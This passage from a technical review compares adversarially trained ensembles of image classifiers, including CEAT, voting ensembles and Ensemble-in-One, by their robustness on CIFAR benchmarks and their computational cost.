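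CEAT uses disagreement in a different way. When it trains member $a$, it makes adversarial examples $\tilde{x}$ against the whole ensemble and looks at the probabilities $h_b$ and $h_c$ that the other two members give to the correct label. If those differ widely, member $a$ may decide the vote, so the image receives more weight:

$$e^{\mu\,|h_b(\tilde{x}) - h_c(\tilde{x})|} \; \lVert f_a(\tilde{x}) - f_a(x) \rVert^2.$$

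The second factor penalises member $a$ for changing its output when the attacker alters the image. With $\mu = 5$, an image on which the other two members differ by 0.6 counts about 20 times as much as one on which they agree. CEAT therefore finds the images near the ensemble's decision boundary and trains each member to change its output less when they are attacked, rather than rewarding members for being different.

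| Method | Unaltered images | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAL | 79.6% | 42.6% | 34.7% |
| ADP | 84.2% | 46.0% | 36.1% |
| TRS | 80.4% | 45.7% | 39.1% |
| DVERGE | 85.4% | 48.7% | 44.3% |
| CEAT | 85.7% | 59.3% | 51.8% |

On CIFAR-100, CEAT kept 27.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 18.9% for DVERGE.

Most of this lead remains when CEAT's new term is removed. Li and colleagues tested their training procedure without the term, training each member only on examples made against the whole ensemble. That version reached 56.4% under PGD, more than any of the four diversity methods. They do not give its AutoAttack figure, and the methods differed in other training settings, but the result is consistent with *Strength in Numbers*. Attacking the ensemble as a whole during training seems to matter more than explicitly encouraging diversity.

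CEAT's 51.8% is still an upper limit. Its accuracy drops 7.5 points from PGD to AutoAttack, compared with 4.5 for DVERGE, so its robustness depends more on the choice of attack. An attack designed for ensembles, such as MORA, might lower CEAT's accuracy further.

### Does it help to mix designs as well?

In nearly all these ensembles, the networks share one architecture and differ only in their weights. In one exception, Li and colleagues replaced the three ResNet-20 networks with a ResNet-20, a ResNet-26 and a ResNet-32, which are the same design at three depths. In a separate test, they used four ResNet-20s. The table shows CEAT's results on CIFAR-10.

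| Members | Unaltered images | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three ResNet-20s | 85.74% | 59.25% | 51.75% |
| ResNet-20, ResNet-26 and ResNet-32 | 84.87% | 58.16% | 52.77% |
| Four ResNet-20s | 85.14% | 59.08% | 53.16% |

Mixing depths appears to gain a point under AutoAttack, but the deeper members also need more computation. The main blocks of the three mixed networks have 18, 24 and 30 convolutional layers, 72 in total, the same as four ResNet-20s. With equal computation, the four ResNet-20s were slightly more robust than the mixed set. They also led by 0.2 to 0.7 points under AutoAttack when Li and colleagues trained the members with DVERGE or two more recent methods. These differences are small and the three designs are very similar, so the test provides little evidence about mixing more distinct architectures. It provides no evidence that mixing depths improves joint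 adversarial training.

Differences in training can make an ensemble more robust. Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, took seven networks, each adversarially trained in a different way, and looked for the best three. The ensemble returns the label that most of its members choose. They tested it with an attack on the whole ensemble, which at each step targeted the least confident of the members that were still right.

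An ensemble of three copies trained with one method, TRADES, kept 54.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this attack, only slightly more than the 54.1% that a single such network kept under AutoAttack. Replacing two of the copies with networks trained by other methods raised accuracy to 57.3%, although one of the replacements had only 46.9% alone. The best three of the seven networks together reached 59.8%, compared with 57.6% for the strongest of the three alone. At the time, every published model above 59% had trained on additional unlabelled images.

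The voting rule was important. When Devvrit and colleagues instead summed the raw scores of the three differently trained networks, accuracy was 51.9%, below that of the best member. The weakest network was often wrong with high confidence, and its scores outweighed those of two correct networks.

Their method for choosing members resembles forward selection, but it uses attacked images. They attacked each network separately, then scored every possible trio by how many of the altered images at least two of its members labelled correctly. This requires attacking seven networks instead of 35 trios. In each of three runs, the trio that did best under the full attack was among the top three by this score. The 2.2-point gain over the best member is probably a little too high, because they tested all 35 trios and reported the highest results. The trio also needs three times as much computation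 per image, and they did not compare it with a single larger network.

Together these studies suggest that training can provide much of the diversity that ensemble search looks for in architectures. Hwang and colleagues similarly found that changing how a design was trained reduced transfer almost as much as changing the design.

### Many paths inside one network

Another way to deal with the cost is to train many members but use only one. Cai, Ning and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble-in-One*, start from a ResNet-20 and replace each of its 21 convolutional layers with two copies that have separate weights. A gate in each layer picks one of the copies, which gives $2^{21}$, or about two million, possible paths through the network. Training works as follows:

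1. Train randomly drawn paths on ordinary images.
2. At each later step, draw three paths at random.
3. For each path, make images that expose its weaknesses, as DVERGE does.
4. Train each path to label the images made against the other two correctly.
5. At the end, keep one path, discard the rest of the network and train that path a little longer.

The large network works like a supernet, but all its paths have the same architecture and differ only in their weights. Training $N$ members with DVERGE takes time proportional to $N^2$, because every member learns from every other. The large network's training time depends on the three paths drawn at each step, not on the two million available. Storage only doubles during training, and the deployed network uses the same resources as one ResNet-20.

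A single path was much more robust than a single DVERGE member. Against 50 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.01, by an attacker with full knowledge of the deployed network, the path kept 52.4% accuracy, while one member of an eight-member DVERGE ensemble kept 27.8%. Cai and colleagues say that one path outperforms whole ensembles trained by earlier methods. However, Yu and colleagues measured 59.1% for all eight DVERGE members together under PGD at the same budget. The two tests are not identical, but the results suggest that the full ensemble is still more robust than one path, though it runs eight networks instead of one.

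This advantage over single DVERGE members largely disappears at the usual budget of 0.03, where the path kept only 3.4% accuracy and the DVERGE member 0.1%. When Cai and colleagues added adversarial training to both methods, the path was no more robust than a DVERGE member. They suggest that adversarial training leaves the network less capacity for learning varied features.

Combining paths also helps less than combining separate networks, because attacks transfer between the paths far more often than between DVERGE members. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the weights the paths share. Even so, an ensemble of three paths kept 61.5% accuracy at 0.01, about ten points more than a single path.

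A network with shared weights could also contain different architectures, if someone can train it to be robust. Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab (2025), in *ProARD*, did this for a network with more than $10^{19}$ subnetworks of different depths and widths. When they trained it by updating randomly drawn subnetworks, even the most accurate of 2,000 sampled afterwards was about 13 points less accurate than a separately trained ResNet-50. They instead started with the largest network and used it to teach the others, first varying only the width, then also the depth, and then also the number of channels inside each block. This raised accuracy by 13% and robustness by 14% compared with random drawing.

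NESBS also updates randomly drawn candidates, so adding adversarial training to its supernet might not be enough. But Guo and colleagues drew candidates at random and got good results after briefly training each one further, perhaps because their candidates were closer in size. Mousavi and colleagues use their method to pick one network for each kind of device and do not combine the subnetworks.

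### Which comparisons hold the cost constant

Only two of the experiments with adversarial training compare models that use equal resources. Grefenstette and colleagues matched them deliberately, and two jointly trained copies beat one network of similar size by five points. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the match seems accidental, and copies did slightly better than mixed depths. Devaguptapu and colleagues gave their ensemble of random cells the same number of cells as one standard network, but without adversarial training. Shu and colleagues compared ensembles of equal size with one another, but never with a single network three times as large.

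Ensembles look even better in a comparison across papers. A standard ResNet-20 has about 0.27 million weights, so CEAT's three members have about 0.8 million in total, less than a fifth of ARNAS's 4.5 million. Yet accuracy under AutoAttack is almost the same, at 51.8% for CEAT and 52.7% for ARNAS. The comparison is rough, because the two were trained differently and AutoAttack probably overstates the ensemble's robustness. If it holds up, it favours several small networks over one large one, but CEAT's networks all use a 2015 design that did not come from architecture search.

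No published study appears to combine a search for an ensemble of architectures, adversarial training of its members, and an attack on the whole ensemble. Shu and colleagues' study includes only the search. Peng and colleagues adversarially trained forty subnetworks and tested them with an attack that used all forty, but the subnetworks came from four hand-designed architectures. In their survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite robust architecture search and diverse ensembles as separate uses of evolutionary algorithms.

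The benchmark by Wu and colleagues would reduce the computation needed for such a study, since it identifies the architectures that are most robust individually. But we can't tell from robust accuracy which images two architectures both get wrong, or whether one perturbation can fool both. Choosing a set would still require attacking combinations of trained networks.
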